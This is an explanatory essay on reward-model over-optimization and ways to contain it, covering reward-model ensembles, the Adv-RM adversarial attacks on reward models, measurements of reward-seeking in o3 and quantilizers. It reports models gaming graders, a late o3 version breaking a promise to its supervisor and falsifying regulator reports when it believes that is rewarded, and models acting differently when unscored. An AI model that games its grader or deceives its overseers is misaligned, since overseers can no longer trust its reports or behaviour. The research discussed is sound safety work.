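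The larger reward model in this study learned from the same data as the smaller ones, so it could have shared their errors. The researchers therefore also had PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen these data, compare the answers. Neither model is a perfect substitute for human judges, but the evidence of shared errors is fairly convincing because anyone can check an answer's length and format.

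### What a noisy truth can hide

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested an ensemble of five reward models on 120 school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question, and the reward models scored them. At least one answer was right for 44 of the questions. The answer with the highest minimum score was right for 13 questions, the answer with the highest mean score was right for 12, and the answer scored highest by the best single reward model was right for 9.

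These differences are too small to show which rule is best. Averaged over all possible groups, using five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model solved only about 3% of the questions per attempt, so the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit from using the minimum.

In a separate test, averaging four reward models reduced the error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. This implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that adding unbiased reward models brings the result closer to the optimum, but that the gain is limited when the models share the same flawed preferences.

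But the figure of 1.5 depends on treating another reward model, the gold model, as the truth, and Afrin and Shihab show how this can mislead. If the gold model mistakenly scores an answer 1 point too low, every other model appears to overrate it by 1 point, even if they are all correct. Random noise in the gold model therefore looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the gold model instead makes the same mistake as the others, the shared error disappears from the measurements.

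Checking with a second gold model helps only if its errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate gold models from different model families. The models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on the mathematics questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where an answer ranked high by one model was somewhat more likely to be ranked low by the other.

### Training an adversary to find errors

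An ordinary search comes across a reward model's errors while looking for high scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to look for the errors themselves. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model r₁ and a second one, r₂. The adversary writes an answer and receives a reward of

r₁ − λ × r₂

if r₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to that question. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the adversary gains most by finding answers that r₂ scores very badly and r₁ still considers better than average.

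Rewarding disagreement alone would not have worked as well. If λ is 1, an answer that scores 10 and 7 ranks above one that scores 2 and 0 because the gap is larger, even though both models rate the first answer highly. With equal weight on the two models, the success rate in one test fell from 93% to 16%.

In a test with a gold reward model, an attack counted as successful if the target model scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversary succeeded on every test prompt. Ordinary over-optimization, run for three times as long as was best for quality, succeeded on 1.3% of prompts.

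They also attacked three leading reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversary's answer to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. The judges were people, who assessed 50 samples for each method, and two language models.

| Target | Kind of answer it overrated | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
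|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeats the question | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Has no punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% figure shows the risk of treating a larger model's judgments as the truth. Researchers who relied only on Llama 405B would have concluded that most attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model failed, but people judged that most succeeded.

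Adv-RM searches for answers on which the reward models disagree, so its successes are little evidence of errors the models share. Attacks on the Skywork model had a weak effect on other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. Using the lowest score from all three models would therefore probably reject many of these answers.

The experiments also suggest that disagreement is a useful warning when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was only −0.05 among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among the adversary's answers. A large disagreement was therefore good evidence that an answer was bad, while penalizing small disagreements would mostly have added noise.

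Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the adversary's answers to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning could also run for two to three times as many steps before quality fell, although the best quality it reached improved only slightly. The whole process took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

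No person checked the labels on these added pairs. For two of the three models above, people judged the attack successful in only about four-fifths of cases, so some of the automatic labels may be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss bad answers that all the reward models rate highly. The attack failed after two rounds, which is evidence that the researchers fixed the kind of errors Adv-RM can find, but a shared bias toward wordy answers could survive any number of rounds.

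### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

A designer can also be pessimistic with only one reward model, by lowering the scores of answers unlike those it normally sees. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they used its error as a penalty:

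adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

A language model with 3 billion parameters generated up to 512 answers per question, and an answer counted as good only if it was correct. In each cell below, the first figure is the highest accuracy at any number of answers, and the second is the accuracy with 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
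| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

The second network learned only from answers to GSM8K questions. On the other two tests, choosing the most familiar-looking answer alone, without the reward model, worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard, a search using the reward model alone nearly always ended with a wrong answer, and adding the penalty only partly corrected this.

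The failed searches had selected answers that the reward model scored highly but the second network scored as unfamiliar. This resembles disagreement within an ensemble, except that the second network doesn't measure whether an answer is good. In one example, a long, incorrect answer ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model alone and 996th with the penalty. That answer also lacked the required format for the final answer, so the penalty's success may come partly from detecting the format, which would help less on tasks without one.

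A more accurate second network did slightly worse, apparently because it also learned to predict the activity for unusual answers. Even a well-chosen network can't detect a wrong answer that looks ordinary, and it can penalize a good answer for being new, much as the robot that avoided lava would have avoided a pot of gold.

### Caution during training

Some recent methods bring the worst case into the training of the language model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the minimum to a technique that trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. If training makes an answer more likely than it was in the reference policy, the change works as an implied reward:

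implied reward = β × log( new probability / reference probability )

The method trains several language models on different subsets of the data, corrects each model's implied reward using the data left out of its training, and takes the lowest corrected reward. This should reduce errors that depend on which comparisons a model was trained on. A mistake present in all the comparisons would still affect every model, so taking the minimum could not remove it.

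Cautious training in one stage can also cause problems in the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied models that learned first from fixed data and then from new answers of their own. More conservative training in the first stage, which kept the models closer to the reference policy, led to more reward hacking in the second, when the models produced unfamiliar answers. Developers usually expect such training to make the second stage safer.

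The study used three reward models trained on random resamples of the data. These models supplied both the score and the estimate of uncertainty, so the estimate would miss any error common to all three. The result suggests that designers should test cautious methods over the whole of training instead of one stage at a time, but it doesn't show that taking the minimum is harmful.

### Can training produce a system that pursues the score?

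In the experiments so far, selection produced high scores whether or not the language model had any idea how its answers were scored. A more capable model might learn to represent its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and try to satisfy it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

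One method tests whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. Researchers make two copies of the model and train each on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. If both copies follow the grader, they will write in different styles.

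The documents have to describe both parties' preferences. When the researchers changed only one party's preference in early trials, models inferred that others shared it, so a change in style didn't reveal whose preference the model was following.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version and gave them 14 coding tests. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

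They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. One set of documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
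|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would be rewarded. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The method also gave sensible results on models with known training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained one model to cheat on coding tests. That model shifted its style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. But a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, so the difference in shift between versions of a model is more reliable than the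 absolute size of any one shift.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, but it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. In two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers don't distinguish between a model that values the score for its own sake and one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

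In the experiment, the researchers created a conflict between the grader and other parties and observed which side the model took. They didn't use an ensemble, so the results don't show how a reward-seeking model would respond to the minimum of several scores. Such a model might try to work out what all the reward models overrate, and change its answers if it learned that the designers had added another. Even with no wish to harm anyone, a model that adapted in this way would be closer to Wiener's Manichaean devil than AlphaEvolve's search, which had no beliefs about its scoring code.

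Reward-seeking also makes it harder to measure true quality. Researchers usually test a system with a judge that played no part in its training. If the system can guess what that judge rewards, it may do well on the test by catering to the judge, and behave differently when it believes nobody is scoring it.

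## Is it better to strengthen the set or to restrain the search?

If the true value function is missing from the admissible set, a powerful search may choose a plan that every function in the set overrates. Designers can strengthen the set so that it omits less, or restrain the search so that it is less likely to reach plans where the omissions matter. Researchers disagree about which approach is more promising for very capable AI systems, and some think no set of value functions could be strong enough.

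### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, proposed a design rule called the non-adversarial principle. He argued that an AI system and the people running it should never come into conflict by design, so nobody should run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. If designers don't want a system to act on the internet, Yudkowsky would first ask how to build one that wouldn't try to even if it were connected, rather than simply disconnecting it. If the plan is for the system to look for a way out and fail, its safety depends on the designers having thought of every way out.

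Yudkowsky would disconnect the system as well. A nuclear power station has a containment building in case the core melts down, but the operators don't plan on a meltdown. If a system tried to get past its barriers, its designers should be surprised and look for the assumption that failed.

Nature doesn't break this rule, because it is only part of a calculation, but the program's own search can. When the warehouse program found the plan that counted every pallet twice, the owners were relying on V to reject it.

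Yudkowsky admits that nobody knows how to follow the principle in general. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Many searches we want to run contain smaller searches we don't want, and if we block one bad strategy, the system may find a similar one.

### When a high score is the goal

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied this principle to systems that choose plans by their scores. He divided such a system into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. Suppose we want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor's only aim is a high score, it will prefer a plan that makes the grader wrongly predict a trillion diamonds over one that would produce a million. A more capable actor is more likely to find such a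 plan.

A program that scores every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score has the same problem. In one of Turner's examples, the grader is a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan. There are so many possible plans that one of them would impair these people's judgment and make them give it an enormous score. This can happen even if the grader is just a formula for scoring imagined plans and the program has no real grader to tamper with.

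Turner thought a simpler goal wouldn't help much, since a capable enough actor could fool a grader of flower planting just as it could fool a grader of human values. He also advised against adding more graders. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

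Max-min is a grader in this sense, and if v* is in V, it never overrates a plan, so the actor has no mistake to exploit. Turner accepted that such graders exist in theory but thought we would never find one. For max-min, then, he is in effect predicting that coverage will fail. This seems plausible when a few written functions must score every conceivable plan, but much less so when the program can only choose from a short list of actions. Turner agreed that the problem would be fairly tame in that case.

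### Can a system want the right thing instead?

Turner proposed building systems that care about diamonds rather than about a grader's opinion of their plans. He compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first child wants only to find plans that his mother would rate as hard-working. As he gets smarter, he may notice that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near the teacher. The second child wants to work hard, so although he may still make mistakes, he has no reason to look for mistakes in anyone's ratings.

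Turner also argued that values don't have to be exact. A person's liking for candy consists of many habits and associations, and it would survive the loss of a few of them. By contrast, one badly overrated plan can ruin a search over all plans. A system that can think about its own thinking would also try to avoid ideas that might mislead it, since being misled would get it fewer diamonds.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that the programmer still faces the same problem. If she trains a system to value diamonds directly, but its idea of a diamond differs slightly from hers, it will find a way to make diamonds that it considers brilliant and she considers a loophole. Leaving the programmer out of the description, as Turner does, hides this conflict but doesn't remove it. Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real target was simple graders that never improve. After they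 talked, Turner blamed the apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing and explained that he objected only to systems whose main or only aim is a high grade. Someone who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader without trying to fool it.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, similarly objected that both kinds of system have to learn from people what is good, and either can learn it wrong. The mother might accidentally raise a child who loves difficulty for its own sake and takes harder and harder courses while his grades fall. A designer might reward a system for showing a picture of diamonds to its camera, and end up with one that values pictures. Turner replied that a system that valued diamonds would at least make diamonds, while an actor devoted to its grader's scores might not, even if the grader cared about diamonds.

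Turner's reply is reasonable, but designers can't just decide to build the second child, because they usually train systems with scores. Turner distinguished being trained by a grader from wanting its approval, but the first may lead to the second. In the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of o3 depended more on what they believed the grader wanted. A warehouse program trained on ledger-based scores might learn to care about getting medicine to the town or about the ledger itself. It would behave the same either way until it had a chance to falsify the entries.

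### Does considering fewer plans help?

One critic of Turner's argument pointed out that capable systems may need to generate plans and pick the ones that score well, and that nobody has a safe substitute. If so, designers still have to find something safe for the system to maximize. Turner answered that he objected only to designs that require a grader to be right about every possible plan, not to planning itself.

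The cryptographer Wei Dai argued that if one company builds a system that searches for the best plan and another builds one that doesn't, the second system will lose in a fair competition. Turner thought this was backwards, arguing that a system that considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its judgment from the most misleading ones, and would do better to ignore large parts of the space of plans.

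Dai then asked whether such a system isn't still maximizing over the plans it hasn't ruled out. Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the work is thinking of them. Shah answered that three good plans don't appear at random, so something must have selected them.

We can put numbers on Shah's point. With three worthless plans, the optimizer's curse came to 0.85 standard deviations. If each of the three was already the highest-scoring of a thousand ideas under the same estimates, the final choice is the highest-scoring of 3,000, and its estimate is about 3.5 standard deviations too high. Looking at only three finalists helps if the process that produced them didn't share the grader's errors, for instance because it drew on plans that have worked before.

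Dai also objected that people don't consider every possible plan either, and they still join cults, fall for scams and invent harmful ideologies. Turner attributed much of this to other people who deliberately spread such ideas. Dai thought that many such ideas come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that a system as capable as a whole society would have to do as much searching as a society does. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that a system that comes across them by accident is still safer than one that looks for them.

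Dai also noted that charities which fund projects receive many proposals, some of them deceptive, and respond by improving their evaluations rather than giving up on them. Turner distinguished coping with dishonest applicants who already exist from designing new ones who care only about the funder's rating. He is right that we shouldn't create such applicants if we have a choice. But the example shows that an imperfect evaluator can be useful against opponents of roughly its own ability, and designers often face such opponents.

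Some evaluators are more exposed to exploitation than others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers "helper" models, which help to train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained to increase the helper's output, or if it understands its situation well enough to know that the helper is there. It is less likely to exploit a helper whose output has little to do with its goal, such as a tool that inspects the main system's internal workings. The risk also grows with the main system's ability and computing resources. These differences of degree suggest that designers can often reduce the pressure on a set of value functions even if they can't eliminate it.

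### Picking at random from the best plans

A quantilizer, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, restrains the search by a definite amount. The designer needs a trusted distribution, p, which gives the probability that a source that already behaves acceptably, such as experienced warehouse managers, would produce each plan. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to p. For q = 0.001, a program could collect 10,000 plans from managers, or from a model that imitates them, and pick one of the ten best at random.

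Let h(x) be the harm that plan x would do. We can measure harm in any way we like, as long as it is never negative. Let Q(x) be the probability that the quantilizer picks x. Plans outside the top fraction have no chance, and the chance of any other plan rises from p(x) to at most p(x)/q. So

sum of Q(x)h(x) ≤ sum of (p(x)/q)h(x) = (1/q) × (expected harm under p)

Suppose one in a million of a manager's plans causes a disaster, which we count as a harm of 1. The baseline expected harm is then 0.000001. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.000001/0.001 = 0.001, or one disaster in a thousand choices. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous plans are in the top thousandth. A program that always chose the highest-scoring plan could cause a disaster every time.

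The proof uses neither the score nor V, so the bound also covers harms that the designers forgot. If managers rarely propose deliveries that exhaust the drivers, the quantilizer will rarely choose them, even though no function in V accounts for drivers.

Harm can't be negative in this calculation, because the benefits of some plans could then offset the harm of others in the average. Suppose one plan in a thousand does 1,000 units of harm and every other plan does 1 unit of good. The average harm is 0.001, and dividing by q = 0.001 gives a bound of 1 on the quantilizer's expected harm. But if the harmful plans score highest, the quantilizer picks one every time and does 1,000 units of harm.

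The designer pays for this protection with a lower score. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the trade-off looks like this:

| Fraction q | Average score of the chosen plan | Most expected harm if the baseline is 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | 1 |

Going from the top thousandth to the top millionth raises the score by 1.5 and multiplies the limit on harm by a thousand. Stopping at the top thousandth would give up more of the score if outstanding plans were more common than on a bell curve. But no other method can achieve a higher average score without making some plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under p, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as that limit allows.

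Best-of-N has a similar guarantee. It can return a plan only if that plan appears among the N draws, and the chance of this is at most N times the chance of getting the plan in a single draw. On average, the best of a thousand answers therefore does at most a thousand times the harm of a single answer. Developers who use best-of-N are already restraining the search, whether or not they chose N for that reason.

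### Where quantilizers fail

If one in a thousand managers' plans is disastrous, the bound for q = 0.001 is 1, which gives no protection. The baseline harm has to be much smaller than q, which is hard to establish. To be 95% sure from past records alone that fewer than one plan in a million causes a disaster, the designer would need records of about three million plans with no disaster.

Turner asked where the trusted distribution would come from. If actions are chosen uniformly at random, nearly all sequences achieve nothing, but many of the few that would produce an enormous number of diamonds might do so by first building a dangerous AI system. Human plans are a better starting point, though a model that imitates people may get the probabilities of rare plans wrong. If it produces disastrous plans ten times as often as managers do, the limit on harm also rises tenfold.

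Harm can also accumulate over many choices. If each choice has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, a thousand independent choices will more likely than not cause at least one. Choices can be even more dangerous in combination. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual steps, each of which a manager would take one time in a thousand. Managers would take both one time in a million, but a program that picks from the top thousandth at each step might take both every time.

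Applying the limit to the whole plan prevents this, but it restricts the program much more. Over ten steps, keeping the total factor at 1,000 lets the program pick only from about the top half at each step. Or suppose it plans 250 working days whose scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Picking from the top thousandth every day would give an average total of about 842. Picking one whole-year plan from the top thousandth would give about 53.

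A quantilizer needs a single ranking of plans, so it doesn't settle disagreement about values, though designers could rank plans by their lowest score in V. The quantilizer gives some protection when the program can change the set itself, because the harm measure may include misleading the owners. If managers almost never write dishonest briefings, the quantilizer will seldom do so. But this protection depends on p staying fixed. If managers start copying the program's plans and the designers then update p, a disastrous plan could become up to a thousand times more common in each round.

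### Limiting the damage outside the set

Robust optimization offers ways to strengthen a set without knowing exactly what is missing. Globalized robustness, the method that limited how many of the risky contracts the warehouse program could sell, requires a plan to meet the following condition for every possible u, including those outside U:

f(x,u) ≥ t − α × (distance from u to U)

Here t is the guarantee inside the set, and α is the fastest permitted deterioration outside it. The designer has to choose α and a way to measure distance. If demand may be anything from 0 upwards and U is still 60 to 140, a stricter limit makes the manager order less:

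| Permitted loss per unit of demand below 60 | Best order | Guarantee inside the set |
|---|---|---|
| $10 or more | 60 | $240 |
| $8 | 48 | $192 |
| $5 | 30 | $120 |

Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues study for unknown probability distributions, starts from a target instead of a set. The decision-maker names a result she would accept, then picks the decision whose shortfall from that target grows most slowly as the truth moves away from her best estimate. Suppose our manager's best estimate is a demand of 100, which would allow a profit of $400, and she will accept $320. She should order 80 units. Her profit then falls below the target by at most $8 for each unit by which demand differs from 100, and no other order that meets the target at a demand of 100 has a lower maximum. She wouldn't sell any of the risky contracts, because each one brings in $1 but would lose $299 if demand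 were 0.

She no longer has to decide how wide U should be, but she gives up $80 if her estimate is right, and the shortfall can still be large if it is far off. Both methods also depend on her being able to describe what happens outside the set. They can't protect her from an overloaded floor if her formula omits floor strength.

They also don't fully solve the problem of a set that moves with the plan. One example is the program that could raise the price to $20 but kept using the old range of demand. With a permitted loss of $10 per unit, it would still choose $20 but would order 30 units instead of 60. The possible loss would fall from $360 to $180, but the program would still report a guaranteed profit, now $420.

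### Where the two approaches meet

Applying these methods to value functions requires a measure of the distance between two functions, such as the largest gap between their scores on any plan. With that measure, limiting the distance does nothing, because a function at a distance of 250 can't change any plan's score by more than 250. Both of the owners' functions overrated the ledger plan by 250, so the true function was at least 250 away from V, which the owners could not have known.

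Distance can also be measured as the average gap between the functions over plans drawn from a trusted distribution p. If the functions differ by 250 on a plan that managers would propose one time in a million, and agree on everything else, the distance is 0.00025. A program that always picks that plan loses 250, which is a million times the distance. If α is 1,000, the condition rules out such a program.

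In general, this version of globalized robustness is equivalent to a limit on the search. Suppose the program chooses plan x with probability π(x), and we judge it by its expected score. If π(x) is never more than α × p(x), the average gap under π is at most α times the average gap under p, so the expected score can't fall faster than α allows. Now suppose π(x) is more than α × p(x) for some plan, and the true value function matches a member of V except that it scores this plan lower by H. The program's expected score falls by H × π(x), while the permitted fall is at most H × α × p(x). If H is large enough, the program breaks the condition, whatever guarantee t it started with.

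The program may therefore make any plan at most α times as likely as it was under p, which is the quantilizer's limit with q = 1/α. If V contains a single function, the best choice under this limit is a quantilizer. If V contains several, the program should maximize the worst-case expected score under the same limit, which also deals with disagreement among the functions.

The dispute over whether to strengthen the set or restrain the search is partly about how to describe the same precaution. To guard against every value function that is close to V on familiar plans, designers have to keep the search close to those plans. Penalties for leaving a reference policy serve a similar purpose, though many limit the average departure instead of capping the probability of each plan.

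Designers who know more about what might be missing can allow a wider search. For example, they may disagree about how much night work matters but still list it as something that might matter. They can then include night shifts in the formula with a weight of 0 in every member of V, and measure distance by how far the true weight is from 0. With α = 20, the condition allows at most 20 night shifts. The program can otherwise search freely, but the condition doesn't protect against harms that nobody listed.

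### Adding counterexamples

A set can also grow as designers discover what it lacks. Operations researchers use this approach when an uncertainty set is too large to handle all at once. In a cutting-plane method, the computer finds the best plan for a short list of cases, then searches the full set for the case that hurts this plan most. It adds that case to the list and solves again, stopping when the search finds no case worse for the plan than those already on the list.

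Suppose the manager starts with a demand of 100 as the only case on the list, so the best order is 100 units. The search then finds that a demand of 60 would reduce the profit to $0, and the computer adds 60 to the list. The best order is now 60, the worst profit anywhere in U is $240, and the process stops with only two of the range's 81 whole-number demands on the list. The answer has the full max-min guarantee because the search covered all of U. If the search had missed the worst case, the guarantee could be false.

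With value functions, somebody has to supply a function that wasn't in V. The owners might run the planning program, find the plan that counts every pallet twice, send a clerk to count the pallets, and add a function that uses the clerk's count. This rules out every plan that inflates the ledger, so one counterexample can remove a large class of errors. But the next plan might fill the warehouse with pallets of empty boxes. Each round takes another search and another inspection, and V may grow until max-min rejects every useful plan.

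The owners also can't rely on a proof to know when to stop, because nobody can search through value functions that nobody has thought of. If they inspect 300 independently generated plans and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the same program produces plans with visible faults less than 1% of the time. They learn little from this about a more powerful program, and nothing about faults the inspectors can't see.

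Read literally, the non-adversarial principle would forbid this method, since the method deliberately searches for plans that would hurt us. But people inspect these plans instead of carrying them out, which makes testing much safer than relying on V during real operation, provided that the search can't act outside the test and that reading a plan can't itself do harm, as it did to the graders in Turner's example.

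Counterexamples are most useful for missing functions, and they can help with a movable edge if the inspectors look for it. A reviewer who compares the program's briefing with the facts might notice that it makes the medicine look unimportant, but only if the briefing hasn't already persuaded her. The method doesn't help settle disagreements, and adding functions usually creates more of them.

Another reason not to add every check to V is that the program gains by fooling the clerk once the clerk's count is part of its score, but not while the count is only an inspection. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that exploitation is more likely when the count is part of the score. The owners could keep a second clerk whose counts never affect the program's score or training, and use those counts only to decide whether to keep running the program. This isn't perfectly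 safe either, because if they rebuild the program each time the second clerk finds a problem, they will eventually be selecting for programs that the second clerk can't catch.
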